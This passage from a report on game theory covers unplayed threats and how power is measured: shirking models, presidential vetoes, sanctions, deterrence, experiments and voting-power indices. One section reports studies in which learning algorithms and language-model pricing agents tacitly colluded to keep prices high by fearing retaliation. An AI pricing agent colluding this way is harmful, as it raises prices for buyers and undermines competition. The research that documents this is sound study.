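Employment gives a worked example in which the holder of the threat needs no bet, accident or reputation. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked why wages don't fall until everyone has a job. In their model an employer can't always see whether someone is working. A worker who shirks saves the cost of effort, *e*, but the employer catches shirkers at a rate *q* per year and dismisses them. If having a job is worth *V*ᴱ to the worker and being unemployed is worth *V*ᵁ, the worker will work if

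*q*(*V*ᴱ − *V*ᵁ) ≥ *e*.

This is the no-shirking condition. The left side is the yearly rate at which a shirker gets caught, multiplied by what the worker loses if dismissed. If a dismissed worker could find an equally good job at once, the left side would be 0 and everyone would shirk.

To get the wage, let *z* be the unemployment benefit, *r* the interest rate, *s* the rate at which jobs end for other reasons and *a* the rate at which unemployed people find work. A job is then worth (*w* − *e* − *z*)/(*r* + *s* + *a*) more than unemployment, where *w* is the wage. When unemployment is steady at a rate *u*, as many people leave jobs as find them, which makes *s* + *a* equal to *s*/*u*. Putting these into the condition gives

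*w* ≥ *z* + *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*r* + *s*/*u*).

Suppose that workers need a wage of 1 to compensate them for their effort, there is no unemployment benefit and the interest rate is 5%. Employers take six months on average to catch a shirker (*q* = 2), and a fifth of jobs end each year for other reasons. With 10% unemployment, employers must pay about 2 to prevent shirking. With 5% unemployment, they must pay about 3, because dismissal is less of a threat when workers can find new jobs sooner. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage grows without limit.

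Employers pay just enough to satisfy the condition, so everyone works and nobody loses a job for shirking. In Acemoglu's (2024) derivation in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 6*, only people whose jobs end for other reasons become unemployed. The rate *q* at which employers would catch shirkers helps set everyone's wage but does not appear in the formula for how many people lose their jobs.

The threat is credible because an employer who caught a shirker would want to dismiss them. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that the alternative, a wage cut, would only give the worker more reason to shirk. They also consider making workers post a bond that they would lose if they shirked. But the employer could then profit by falsely accusing honest workers and keeping their bonds. A worker who expected to lose the bond either way would have no reason to work.

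Bowles and Gintis (2007), in *Power*, use cases like this to argue that power can exist in a competitive market as long as contracts are incomplete, which here means that no court could enforce a promise to work hard. In their account, one party has power over another if it can advance its interests by threatening the other with sanctions and the other can't do the same in return. An employer in the Shapiro-Stiglitz model meets this test. A dismissed worker would lose *e*/*q*, or half a year's effort in the example. The employer could immediately hire an identical person at the same wage, so a worker's threat to quit would be a threat only to the worker.

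Naidu (2021), in *Varieties of Private Economic Power*, calls this short-side power because there are fewer jobs than people who want them. He stresses that employers can impose large losses on workers while losing little themselves. Bowles and Gintis allow that such power can make both sides better off, and in the model people with jobs are better off than the unemployed. Employers' advantage is smaller where hiring and training a replacement is expensive.

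### More than one equilibrium

It is not always obvious who holds a threat, because some games have several equilibria that favour different players. Slantchev analyses a crisis in which two players decide whether to escalate without seeing each other's choice. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1, and if neither does, both get 0. In one equilibrium, player 1 escalates and player 2 backs down to avoid the −5. In another, the roles are reversed. The mutual escalation that deters the loser doesn't happen in either equilibrium, and the payoffs are symmetrical, so they don't show which player has the advantage.

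The repeated take-or-share game has the same problem. However patient B is, it is also an equilibrium for A to take every year and B always to accept. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find many equilibria when the supply of rivals is endless. The labour market model in Rey and Stiglitz's later paper, *Moral Hazard and Unemployment in Competitive Equilibrium*, can have one equilibrium in which employers fire workers and another in which they don't.

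The power is still real, but a claim about it has to specify an equilibrium and explain why the players expect that one. Sometimes the explanation is that one side can commit itself first. If player 2 in the crisis game can visibly remove its own option of backing down, player 1 has to choose between −5 and −1, so it backs down and player 2 gets 1. Without this move, player 2 would get 1 or −1 in the two equilibria above, or −0.2 on average in a third, in which each side escalates with probability 1/5. If neither side can commit itself, their expectations may come from custom or past experience, so two pairs of players with identical payoffs can differ in who has power over whom.

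### Bluffs that nobody tests

Equilibrium normally requires each player to be right about what the others would do, even at points that play never reaches. Players who learn only from experience cannot check their beliefs about those points. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed self-confirming equilibrium, a weaker concept in which each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs have to be right only about what the player observes.

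Suppose A and B play the empty version repeatedly and B would accept. If A wrongly thinks that B would punish with a probability above 1/3, A shares. Because A shares, A never finds out what B would do, so the mistake can last indefinitely. An outsider would see the same behavior as in the credible version. B gets its way for as long as A believes the bluff, but this advantage comes from A's mistake rather than from B's readiness to punish, so it isn't the kind of power B has in the credible version.

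Bluffs are less stable when the person being bluffed is patient. Suppose A has a discount factor *d* and thinks there is a probability *p* that B will always punish, and that otherwise B never will. Taking once to find out costs A 2 if B punishes, after which A goes back to sharing. If B was bluffing, A gains 1 in that year and in every later one. Testing is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*) > 2*p*.

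A tests the bluff when *p* is below 1/3 if A cares only about the present, and when *p* is below 5/6 if *d* is 0.9. A patient opponent therefore leaves a bluff untested only if nearly sure that the threat is real. B might punish the first test to deter later ones, but then B's threat to punish that test was not a bluff. If A knows B's payoffs, A can identify the bluff by backward induction, without testing it.

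### Reasoning after an unexpected move

Backward induction assumes that players will choose rationally at every later point, including points that rational players would never reach. Rosenthal describes a game in which the second player gets a turn only if the first has made a move that is not part of any Nash equilibrium. The second player must then predict what the first will do next, and it is unclear why the second should expect the first to act rationally. Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and Robert Stalnaker developed this objection in the 1980s and 1990s. Binmore argued that a theory of rational play must also explain what to think about someone who has just played irrationally. Reny showed that in many games the players cannot keep believing in one another's rationality at every position. Stalnaker argued that a player's conclusions from a surprising move depend on how that player revises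 beliefs, which rationality alone does not determine.

The take-or-share game avoids the problem because B moves last. If A takes, B may think A is irrational, but B only has to compare a payoff of 1 with a payoff of 0. A's decision to share requires only the belief that B will choose the larger payoff.

Threats in longer games are more exposed to doubt about what the other player will do. In the escalation game from the start of the report, the defender resists because it expects the challenger to back down. But a sensible challenger would not have escalated, so a defender who sees an escalation may wonder whether this challenger will back down. If the defender thinks the challenger will attack with probability *x*, resisting is worth 10(1 − *x*) − 15*x*, while giving in is worth −10. The defender does better to resist as long as *x* is below 0.8. The threat to resist can therefore withstand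 a good deal of doubt, though a challenger who seemed reckless enough could overcome it. Schelling similarly observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Doubts about later moves can also strengthen a threat. In another of Rosenthal's examples, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue, and under backward induction the first player stops at once. Rosenthal supposes instead that players usually choose the better option but are more likely to make a mistake when the difference is small. The player at the last move then stops with probability 0.9, and the player at the move before stops with probability 0.78. At earlier moves, continuing becomes more and more likely, until it is certain. He argues that the same thing would happen in the chain-store game. If the last rival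 slightly doubts that the store will tolerate its entry, the store has some reason to fight the rival before, which gives that rival a larger doubt. The doubt keeps growing at each step back, and in the early towns the threat of a price war is strong enough to keep most rivals out.

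## What evidence shows unplayed threats at work?

In the take-or-share game, A shares whether B's threat is credible, redundant, or a bluff that A believes. Evidence that a threat is working must therefore come from something that differs among these three cases.

### An agency that Congress rarely punished

Political scientists disagreed about whether Congress controlled agencies like the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress seldom held hearings on these agencies and gave little attention to their budgets and appointments, so many scholars concluded that the agencies ran themselves. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), pointed out that the same facts fit the opposite theory. An agency obeys if it expects Congress to punish disobedience with hearings and budget cuts, a threat they called the "club behind the door".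 Congress then has no reason to hold hearings.

Weingast and Moran tested the theories by checking whether the FTC's behaviour changed when its overseers' wishes changed, which is the preference-sensitivity test applied to real data. They measured senators' wishes by ratings from a liberal campaign group, which on their own predicted 82% of individual votes on FTC matters. From 1964 to 1976, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer-credit law, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses, when the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it had higher ratings.

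After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's fourteen members remained. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted some of the FTC's most controversial work. Weingast and Moran thought that a new subcommittee was reversing the old one's policy, and that the FTC could not immediately drop the cases it had already started. Newspapers instead described an agency that had escaped control.

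Terry Moe replied in 1987 that the theory left out presidents, courts and the agency's own leaders, and that a correlation between senators' ratings and the FTC's cases did not show that Congress was in control. Weingast and Moran's own history gives another reason for doubt. Senators on the subcommittee held hearings on subjects the FTC later took up, and they helped pass a law confirming its powers. In 1977 the parent committee's former chief of staff became the FTC's chairman. People who already shared the senators' aims would have pursued consumer cases without any threat, just as A shares anyway in the redundant version. Congress may have controlled the agency by influencing who ran it, but that is a different kind of power from an unplayed threat.

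### Removing the threat and forcing the deviation

Two experiments would distinguish the three cases. One is to remove the threat, make sure A knows it is gone, and see whether A still shares. The other is to force A to take and see what B does.

| | What an observer sees | If B can no longer punish | If A has to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat | A shares | A takes | B punishes |
| Redundant threat | A shares | A shares | B punishes |
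| Bluff that A believes | A shares | A takes | B accepts |

Both experiments are needed. Removing the threat shows whether it affected A, but a bluff would also affect A if A believed it. Forcing the deviation shows whether B would punish, but B would also punish in the redundant version. Researchers can rarely run either experiment outside a laboratory, so they look for situations that resemble them.

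### Vetoes that presidents don't use

Congress can override a US president's veto only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. *The Presidential Veto* by Cameron reports that presidents vetoed only about 2% of enactments between 1945 and 1992. For very important bills under divided government, when the president's opponents control Congress, the rate was as high as 20%. But even then presidents signed most of what reached them. Either Congress had already changed the bills to avoid a veto, or the presidents would have liked them anyway.

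Researchers can't directly test what happens when the veto is removed because, as Cameron points out, there has never been a president without it. In a 1988 study of annual spending bills, reviewed by Cameron and McCarty (2004), Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins instead compared situations where a veto threat would be credible with situations where it would be empty.

Suppose that spending on a programme falls to 50 if no bill passes, that each side prefers budgets closer to the figure it wants, and that Congress can't override a veto. If the president wants 80 and Congress wants 120, the president prefers 50 to anything above 110, so Congress has to settle for 110. If instead the president wants 120 and Congress wants 80, vetoing a budget of 80 would leave the president with 50, which is even further from 120. The veto threat is therefore empty, and Congress passes the 80 it wants.

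The veto should therefore help presidents who want to cut spending much more than presidents who want to raise it, and Kiewiet and McCubbins found this pattern in the data. This is good evidence for an unplayed threat. If public opinion were simply moving presidents and Congress in the same direction, which is the obvious alternative explanation, spending should follow presidents who want increases as closely as those who want cuts.

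Most other research is about vetoes that presidents threaten aloud. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) covers 443 non-minor bills from 1945 to 1992, made up of all 162 that presidents vetoed and a sample of 281 that they signed. Presidents threatened to veto 106 of the bills. Congress conceded nothing on 33 of these, made some concessions on 63 and gave in completely on 10.

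Presidents vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress had conceded nothing, and they signed 37 of the 73 on which it had made concessions. These figures make vetoes look more common than they were, because the sample contains every vetoed bill but only a fraction of the signed ones. After correcting for this, Cameron and colleagues estimated that in 53% of cases where the president threatened a veto, Congress made some concessions and the president then signed the bill.

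That result counts against the theory that a threat binds the president to veto anything short of his full demands. If it did, he would not sign half-measures so often. The data better fit Steven Matthews's theory, in which Congress doesn't know what the president would accept and a threat is a warning that he may refuse. In that theory, a president who would sign the bill Congress likes best can still gain by threatening a veto, because Congress can't distinguish him from one who means it. Some of the concessions may therefore have been responses to bluffs.

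The concessions also need to be compared with changes made without a threat, since Congress amends many bills that nobody has threatened. *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (Hassell and Kernell, 2016) makes this comparison for 989 riders, which are unrelated provisions that legislators attach to spending bills the government can't do without. Congress removed an estimated 58% of the riders the president had threatened and 18% of those he had not. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* extends the comparison to all threatened bills that passed between 1985 and 2016, and found that threats kept out about half of the provisions they targeted, again a far higher share than for similar provisions without a threat.

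The main weakness of this comparison is that presidents choose what to threaten. They may pick riders that their allies in Congress were already planning to fight, in which case some of the 40-point difference would have appeared without the threats. Hassell and Kernell used statistical controls to make the two groups comparable, but controls can adjust only for measured differences. Their own explanation also relies heavily on the president's allies. Threats had little or no effect in the House of Representatives but worked in the Senate, where a minority can delay a bill and where a threat made obstruction more likely. A veto threat may therefore succeed partly because the president's party learns from it what to fight over, and not only because Congress expects a veto.

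Simple counts of threats and vetoes are much less informative. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) lists 118 written threats by the Bush administration against non-spending bills. In 93 of these cases the bill never reached the president. But many bills die in Congress without a threat, and the count doesn't track bills that were folded into others. The number of threats also rose from 7 in 2005–2006 to 107 in 2007–2008, after Democrats won control of both chambers. Bush had the same veto power throughout, so the rise reflects more disagreement with Congress rather than more power.

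Congress sometimes wants a veto. In a theory by Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, the president's opponents pass a popular bill because they know he will reject it and look extreme to voters. Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* tested this theory against the view that vetoes happen because Congress misjudges the president. If Congress had misjudged him, the vetoes should have come as a surprise. According to Cameron and McCarty, Gilmour found that newspapers had predicted most of them. A veto that Congress provoked on purpose doesn't show that the president's threat failed to deter, so the number of vetoes doesn't show how often the threat works.

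### Sanctions that stop at the threat

Governments use economic sanctions, such as import bans and cuts in aid, to make other governments change their policies. Until the 1990s most scholars thought sanctions rarely worked, which made it puzzling that governments kept using them. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) offers an explanation from game theory. A country that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has a reason to give in as soon as it hears the threat. Imposed sanctions therefore fall mainly on countries that have already decided to resist. Drezner concluded that most successes should come before any sanctions begin.

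Testing whether unplayed threats work requires data on threats as well as on sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened sanctions in the other 567. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown or unfinished outcomes count as failures, 262 (46%) of the cases that ended with a threat were successes, compared with 314 (37%) of the cases in which sanctions were imposed.

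Older studies that looked only at imposed sanctions would have missed those 262 successes, which support the idea that unplayed threats account for many of the concessions countries make. But their share falls short of Drezner's prediction, because 55% of the successes came after the sanctions had started. Comparing the two success rates also doesn't show the effect of carrying out a threat, because the countries that gave in early differ from those that held out.

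The identical-record problem recurs when researchers decide what to count as a threat. American law provides for sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism, so in a sense the United States is always threatening everyone. Morgan and colleagues left these standing threats out until a country broke the rules, because most countries had no intention of sponsoring terrorism and counting them would make threats look far too successful. This sensibly excludes countries that didn't need deterring, but it also excludes any that would have broken the rules if not for the law, which are the cases where the threat worked best.

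Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, questioned whether the two governments are reasoning about each other at all. They tested a model in which the sender doesn't know whether the target is weak and would give in once sanctions began, or tough and would never give in. A weak target sometimes holds out in the hope that the sender will think it is tough and back down. The model predicts that threats succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sender little and when the sender cares more about the issue. It also predicts that senders will impose sanctions less often when the sanctions would cost the target a lot, because a target that resists despite high costs is probably tough and wouldn't give in.

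The data supported none of these predictions. Morgan and Kobayashi concluded that senders and targets seem to take very little notice of each other, at least in the way the theory describes, and suggested studying sanctions as law enforcement to which firms adjust. For example, a firm might change its practices after reading about a proposed tariff, even if its government has not worked out what the sender will do next. The tests rely on rough measures, since the data set classes expected costs only as minor, major or severe, but they still give reason not to treat every early success as proof of this particular bargaining process. In *Sanction threats*, Morgan (2025) still holds that threats of sanctions often work.

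### Crises that never begin

The same kind of selection affects research on war. To find out what makes deterrence succeed, scholars collected crises in which one state threatened another's ally and the defender warned the challenger to back down. In papers published between 1994 and 2002, James Fearon argued that studying such collections can lead to the wrong answer because the most effective threats prevent a crisis from starting.

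A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 possible challengers, who value a piece of territory at 1, 2, 3, up to 100. If one makes a demand, the defender gives in or resists. A resolute defender resists with probability 0.9 and an irresolute one with probability 0.3, and everyone knows which kind the defender is. A challenger who meets resistance can back down and lose 10, or go to war. Only challengers who value the territory at more than 90 prefer war to backing down.

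A challenger who values the territory at *v* and plans to back down if necessary can expect to gain 0.1*v* − 9 from challenging a resolute defender. This is positive only if *v* is above 90, so only the ten challengers who value the territory most make a demand. These are also the ones who would go to war, so none of them backs down when the defender takes a stand. Against an irresolute defender, the expected gain is 0.7*v* − 3, so all but four of the challengers make a demand. If the defender then takes a stand, 86 of the 96 back down.

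Of the 100 challengers, 90 leave the resolute defender alone, and only 4 leave the irresolute one alone. But an analyst who studied only the crises would find that warnings from resolute defenders never work and that warnings from irresolute ones work 90% of the time. Fearon used this reasoning to explain why, in a well-known collection of crises, an alliance with the threatened state did not make a defender's warnings work more often. Possible challengers already knew about the alliance, so those who went ahead were unusually determined.

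Fearon's argument shows why a failure in a crisis is weak evidence against deterrence, but it doesn't show that deterrence explains the peaceful cases, since some states have neighbours that never wanted their territory. To measure the effect of a resolute defence, a researcher would need to know how many of the states at peace had a neighbour that would have attacked without it.

### Taking the threat away in a laboratory

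Experimenters can remove a threat by changing the rules. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the responder has no choice, and the proposer's division stands. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined the results of many ultimatum experiments and found an average offer of about 40% of the sum. Engel (2011) did the same for dictator games and found an average gift of about 28%.

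On these averages, proposers give away 28% of the money in dictator games, where there is no threat, so the responder's right to refuse accounts for only about 12 percentage points of the 40% offered in ultimatum games. This difference is approximate because the two figures come from different collections of experiments. But Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran both games under matching conditions in 1994 and also found that proposers offered more when the responder could refuse.

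In the ultimatum game, a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so the threat to refuse would be empty. Real responders turn down low offers, and Oosterbeek and colleagues put the average refusal rate at about 16%. Cameron and McCarty note that economists still disagree about why. Whatever the reason, a responder who would rather get nothing than an insulting share has a credible threat. The threat is not entirely unplayed, however, because responders sometimes carry it out. Cameron and McCarty add that the game leaves out much of what matters in a real veto, such as reputation and an audience of voters, and that in 2004 political scientists had done almost no experiments on vetoes themselves.

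Public-goods experiments come closer to the case where the threat stays unused. In a typical version, each of three people gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays half a token to every member. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 30. Someone who contributes nothing while the other two contribute everything ends up with 40, so each person has a reason to hold back. If all three contribute nothing, each is left with 20.

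In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared groups whose members could pay to punish one another by reducing earnings with groups whose members could not. Some groups played 10 rounds and others played 50. People contributed more when punishment was available. In the short games the cost of punishing used up the gains, but in the long ones contributions stayed high, punishment became rare and the groups that could punish earned more. Someone who watched only the later rounds of one of these groups would have seen hardly any punishment, and would have needed the comparison with the groups that lacked it to see that its availability made a difference.

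Players did punish one another in the early rounds, so their later contributions may reflect punishment they had experienced rather than punishment they expected. In an earlier experiment, published in 2000, Ernst Fehr and Gächter had groups play first without punishment, and contributions fell to a low level. When they introduced punishment, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had used it. The restart may explain part of the jump, because contributions often recover for a while when such a game restarts under the same rules. After such a restart they usually fall again, whereas in the groups with punishment they kept rising.

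### Forcing a price cut on pricing programs

When the players are computer programs, an experimenter can also force the deviation by overriding one program's move, then watch how the others respond. Economists have used this method to study whether programs that set prices for competing firms can learn to keep prices high. Two firms can keep prices high if each expects that undercutting the other would start a price war.

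*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program remembered the previous period's prices and learned by trial and error which price earned most over time. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next several periods both returned to roughly their earlier prices. The retaliation generally made the initial cut unprofitable.

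A forced deviation shows that the retaliation exists but not that it explains the high prices, because the same test would also reveal a redundant threat. Calvano and colleagues therefore also varied how much the programs valued future profit. Prices fell as the programs valued it less, as expected if the prospect of a later price war keeps prices high. The retaliation was unplayed only once learning was over. While the programs were still experimenting, they often undercut each other and so learned what would follow.

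Language models can enter a market with expectations they did not learn there. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer studied pricing agents built on such models. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions strongly affected how far above. The researchers also examined the agents' reasoning about moves they did not make, and found that a wish to avoid price wars helped keep prices high. This is evidence about what the agents feared, but an agent could have the same fear even if its rival would never retaliate, as A does when it believes a bluff. The rival's response to a price cut therefore needs a separate test.

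High prices can also arise without threats. Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Kannan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* for a market where one seller uses a standard learning method and the other sets its prices without reacting to the first. For example, suppose production is free, buyers will pay up to 10, and they choose the cheaper seller. The second seller charges 10 in a random 60% of weeks and 5 in the rest. If the first seller charges just under 10, it sells in 60% of weeks and averages about 6. If it charges just under 5, it always sells but averages only about 5. It therefore learns to charge nearly 10, the second seller averages 2, and buyers pay about 8 on average, although competition could have pushed the price close to zero. If an experimenter forced the first seller to cut its price, the second seller would not change how it sets its own.

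## How do game theorists measure this power?

An experiment can show that a threat changes what someone does, but not how much power the threat gives its holder. To measure that, we need a way to assign each player in a game a number. The oldest such measures come from the study of voting.

### Counting decisive votes

Lionel Penrose proposed the Penrose-Banzhaf index in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. A vote is decisive if changing it would change the result. The index is the probability that a player's vote is decisive when each of the others votes yes or no by tossing a coin. With *n* voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so the index is the number of those ways in which the player's vote would be decisive, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

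Suppose a proposal passes if A and at least one of B and C vote for it. B and C can vote in four ways, and A's vote is decisive in the three where at least one of them votes yes, so A scores 3/4. B's vote is decisive only if A votes yes and C votes no, which is one of the four ways A and C can vote, so B scores 1/4, and so does C.

These scores don't depend on who makes the proposal. *The Strategic Power Index* (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg, 2002) discusses what happens if A can make B a final offer in the same committee. A proposes to keep nearly everything, and B accepts because it would otherwise get nothing. B and C then have almost no power, but each still scores 1/4.

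The order of voting doesn't affect the scores either. *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg, 2011) uses a textbook example in which three legislators vote in turn on raising their own pay. Each wants the raise but would rather be on record as opposing it. Under majority rule each scores 1/2, but the first to vote can safely vote no, because the other two must then both vote yes to get the raise.

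Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argued that indices of this kind ignore what the participants want and cannot capture the strategic side of legislative procedure. Napel and Widgrén point out that engineers use the same formula to calculate how much a machine's reliability depends on each of its parts. Unlike machine parts, A and B anticipate what the other will do.

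In the take-or-share game, the same method has a coin toss decide A's move, so B's choice between accepting and punishing affects the result half the time. B therefore scores 1/2 whether B's threat is credible, empty or redundant.

### Getting what you want

Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed a measure in 1999 that does take strategy into account. To calculate their strategic power index, we draw each player's preferred policy and the existing policy at random, solve the game, and record how far the outcome is from what player *i* wanted. Averaging over all the draws gives a distance Δᵢ. We do the same for a dummy player, who has preferences but no moves, to get Δ_d. The index is

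1 − Δᵢ/Δ_d.

A player who always gets exactly what it wants scores 1, and one who does no better than the dummy scores 0.

Suppose three people choose between two policies by majority vote, and each is equally likely to prefer either. A voter loses only when both of the others disagree with it, which happens a quarter of the time. The dummy loses half the time. If losing counts as a distance of 1, the voter's index is 1 − (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, which is also its Penrose-Banzhaf index. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover proved that in simple votes like this one, the strategic power index is the Penrose-Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg accept the result but reply that it treats proposals as random, whereas in a real legislature someone chooses proposals with the coming vote in mind.

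A more serious objection is that the index measures success rather than power. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* illustrates this with a group of boys whose leader suggests what to do each afternoon, subject to a majority vote. The leader's little brother, who has no vote, starts coming along. He tends to like what his brother likes, so he gets his way more often than the boys who vote, and scores higher on the index.

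Schmidtchen and Steunenberg had already argued that averaging over many unrelated sets of preferences removes the effect of luck, and that a dummy whose tastes match a powerful player's doesn't belong in the calculation. This works when preferences are unrelated, but people in politics often have similar interests. Measuring success is also a poor way to detect an unplayed threat, because B gets 2 in both the credible and redundant versions, and averaging over A's possible preferences would merge the two versions into a single score.

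### Moving the outcome

Napel and Widgrén propose measuring a player's power by how far the outcome would move if the player's preferences changed. If three people who prefer 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 choose a number by majority vote, the result is the middle number, 0.5. If the middle voter preferred 0.51 instead, the result would be 0.51, so that voter has a power of 1. If the voter at 0.9 preferred 0.91 instead, the result would stay the same, so that voter has a power of 0. Averaging these values over many possible sets of preferences measures the power the rules give a player, rather than the player's power in one decision.

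The main example has an agenda setter and five voters. The policy is a number from 0 to 1 and is currently 0. The setter makes one proposal, which passes if four voters accept it. Everyone wants the policy to be as close as possible to their own preferred number.

A voter who prefers 0.2 likes 0.4 as much as 0, so it will accept any proposal up to 0.4. In general, voters accept anything up to twice their preferred number. The setter can lose one vote and still pass its proposal, so the outcome depends on the voter with the second-lowest preferred number, *m*. The setter gets its own preferred number, *s*, if *s* is below 2*m*, and otherwise gets 2*m*.

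If *s* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.4, the setter proposes 0.5 and gets it. A small change in *s* would move the outcome by the same amount, and a small change in any voter's preference would not move it, so the setter's power is 1 and each voter's is 0. If *m* is 0.2 instead, the setter proposes 0.4. A small change in *s* now makes no difference, but if *m* rose by 0.01, the outcome would rise by 0.02, so the setter's power is 0 and the second-lowest voter's is 2.

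If all the preferred numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the setter gets its own way with probability 0.625, so its average power is also 0.625. The voters constrain it with probability 0.375. Each of the five is equally likely to be the voter who constrains it, so each has an average power of 2 × 0.375/5 = 0.15. If the five voters acted as one body with preferred number *m*, that body's average power would be 0.75.

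The setter's proposal passes in all of these cases because the setter avoids rejection by asking for less. The voters' power comes entirely from the unplayed threat of rejection, which this measure quantifies.

The older indices can still be good approximations. Napel and Widgrén (2011), in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, compared the two approaches for a procedure in which the European Commission proposes laws and national ministers vote on them. When the Commission's preferences were drawn independently from the same distribution as the ministers', the two methods divided power among the ministers in much the same way. The results differed substantially when the Commission usually wanted what the middle minister wanted. The older indices give credit for every decisive vote, including votes on proposals that the Commission could have passed in its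 preferred form anyway.

### Should the other players be allowed to react?

Napel and Widgrén also describe a version of their measure in which we change a player's action instead of its preferences and keep everyone else's actions the same. This version gives strange results for unplayed threats, because it finds power only where the threat has failed. In the credible version of the take-or-share game, if B's plan changed from punishing to accepting and A went on sharing, the result would still be (2, 2), so B would have no power by this measure. In the empty version, A takes and B accepts. If B punished instead, the result would change from (3, 0) to (0, −1), so B would have some power.

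It is a fixed-policy measure, which holds the other players' behaviour constant while varying one player's own. A recomputed-equilibrium measure lets the others adjust. If we change B's preferences so that B would accept, and solve the credible version again, A takes, which shows that B's readiness to punish mattered. Napel and Widgrén say that neither kind of measure is best in every context. In their work on EU lawmaking, they let the other players adjust.

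### Borrowing another player's preferences

In *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, Görlach and Motz (2023) point out that small changes in preferences can fail to reveal a player's influence. In their example, two players have to agree on a number, and the result is 2.5 if they don't. Player 1 wants 1, player 2 wants 2, and player 1 makes a single offer. Player 2 accepts anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so player 1 offers 1.5. If player 1 wanted 1.01 instead of 1, it would still offer 1.5, so a measure based on small changes assigns player 1 no power. But if player 1 wanted 2, it would offer 2, and the result would change.

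The same thing happens in the credible version of the take-or-share game. A still shares if B's payoff for punishing drops from 1 to 0.9, but takes if it drops to −1.

Görlach and Motz therefore replace all of a player's preferences with those of another player. They compare the effect with what would happen if the player were a dictator, meaning that the outcome was always the one that would result if everybody shared that player's preferences. For two-player games, they set out four axioms, or conditions that a measure should satisfy:

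- A dictator has a power of 1.
- A player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0.
- If a lottery decides which of several games people play, a player's power is the average of its power in those games, weighted by their probabilities. (This applies only if the players would get the same payoffs in each game when they all agreed.)
- If both players get the same fraction of what they could gain from being the dictator instead of the other, each has a power of 1/2.

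They proved that only one formula satisfies all four axioms. It averages the fraction of a player's possible gain that the player gets and the fraction of the other player's possible gain that the other player doesn't get. In the example, player 1 is 0.5 away from what it wants. It would be 0 away if it were the dictator and 1 away if player 2 were, so it gets half its possible gain. The same is true of player 2, so each has a power of 1/2. For larger games, they proposed a formula that satisfies the axioms but did not prove it was the only one.

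### Vetoes in the European Union

Görlach and Motz applied this measure to three EU institutions. The Commission proposes laws, the directly elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers can amend them, and each of the three can stop a proposal. Their data cover 1,016 proposals from 2009 to 2019, of which only 7 were formally rejected. Formal rejections somewhat understate the use of vetoes, because about one in seven of the proposals from the first half of the period failed, usually when work on them stopped.

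One bargaining model gives each of three institutions a preferred level of European integration, estimated from how often the institutions accepted proposals at each stage. Parliament wanted more integration than the other two, whose preferences were close together. The model was then solved with different preferences to see how the results changed.

| Institution | Power in the estimated model |
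|---|---|
| Parliament | .362 |
| Council | .058 |
| Commission | .040 |
| Council and Commission together | .631 |

In most policy areas, the existing policy lay between what Parliament wanted and what the Council and the Commission wanted, so neither side could move it without the other's consent. If Parliament came to want what the Council wants, this deadlock would ease and policy would move. If only the Council came to agree with Parliament, the Commission would still block Parliament's proposals, so the Council looks weak when measured alone. When Görlach and Motz changed the preferences of the Council and the Commission together, their joint power was more than six times the sum of their separate scores.

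Two further calculations support the view that vetoes explain these results. Under an older procedure that gave Parliament no veto, its power in the model falls to about zero and the Council's rises to .925. If every veto stays in place but the Council is never required to be unanimous, the results barely change.

These figures depend on a model that reduces all EU politics to a single question about integration and assumes that existing policies are spread evenly along that scale. With preferences drawn at random instead of estimated, the three institutions have nearly equal power, between .205 and .231. Parliament's high score therefore reflects the institutions' estimated preferences as well as the rules.

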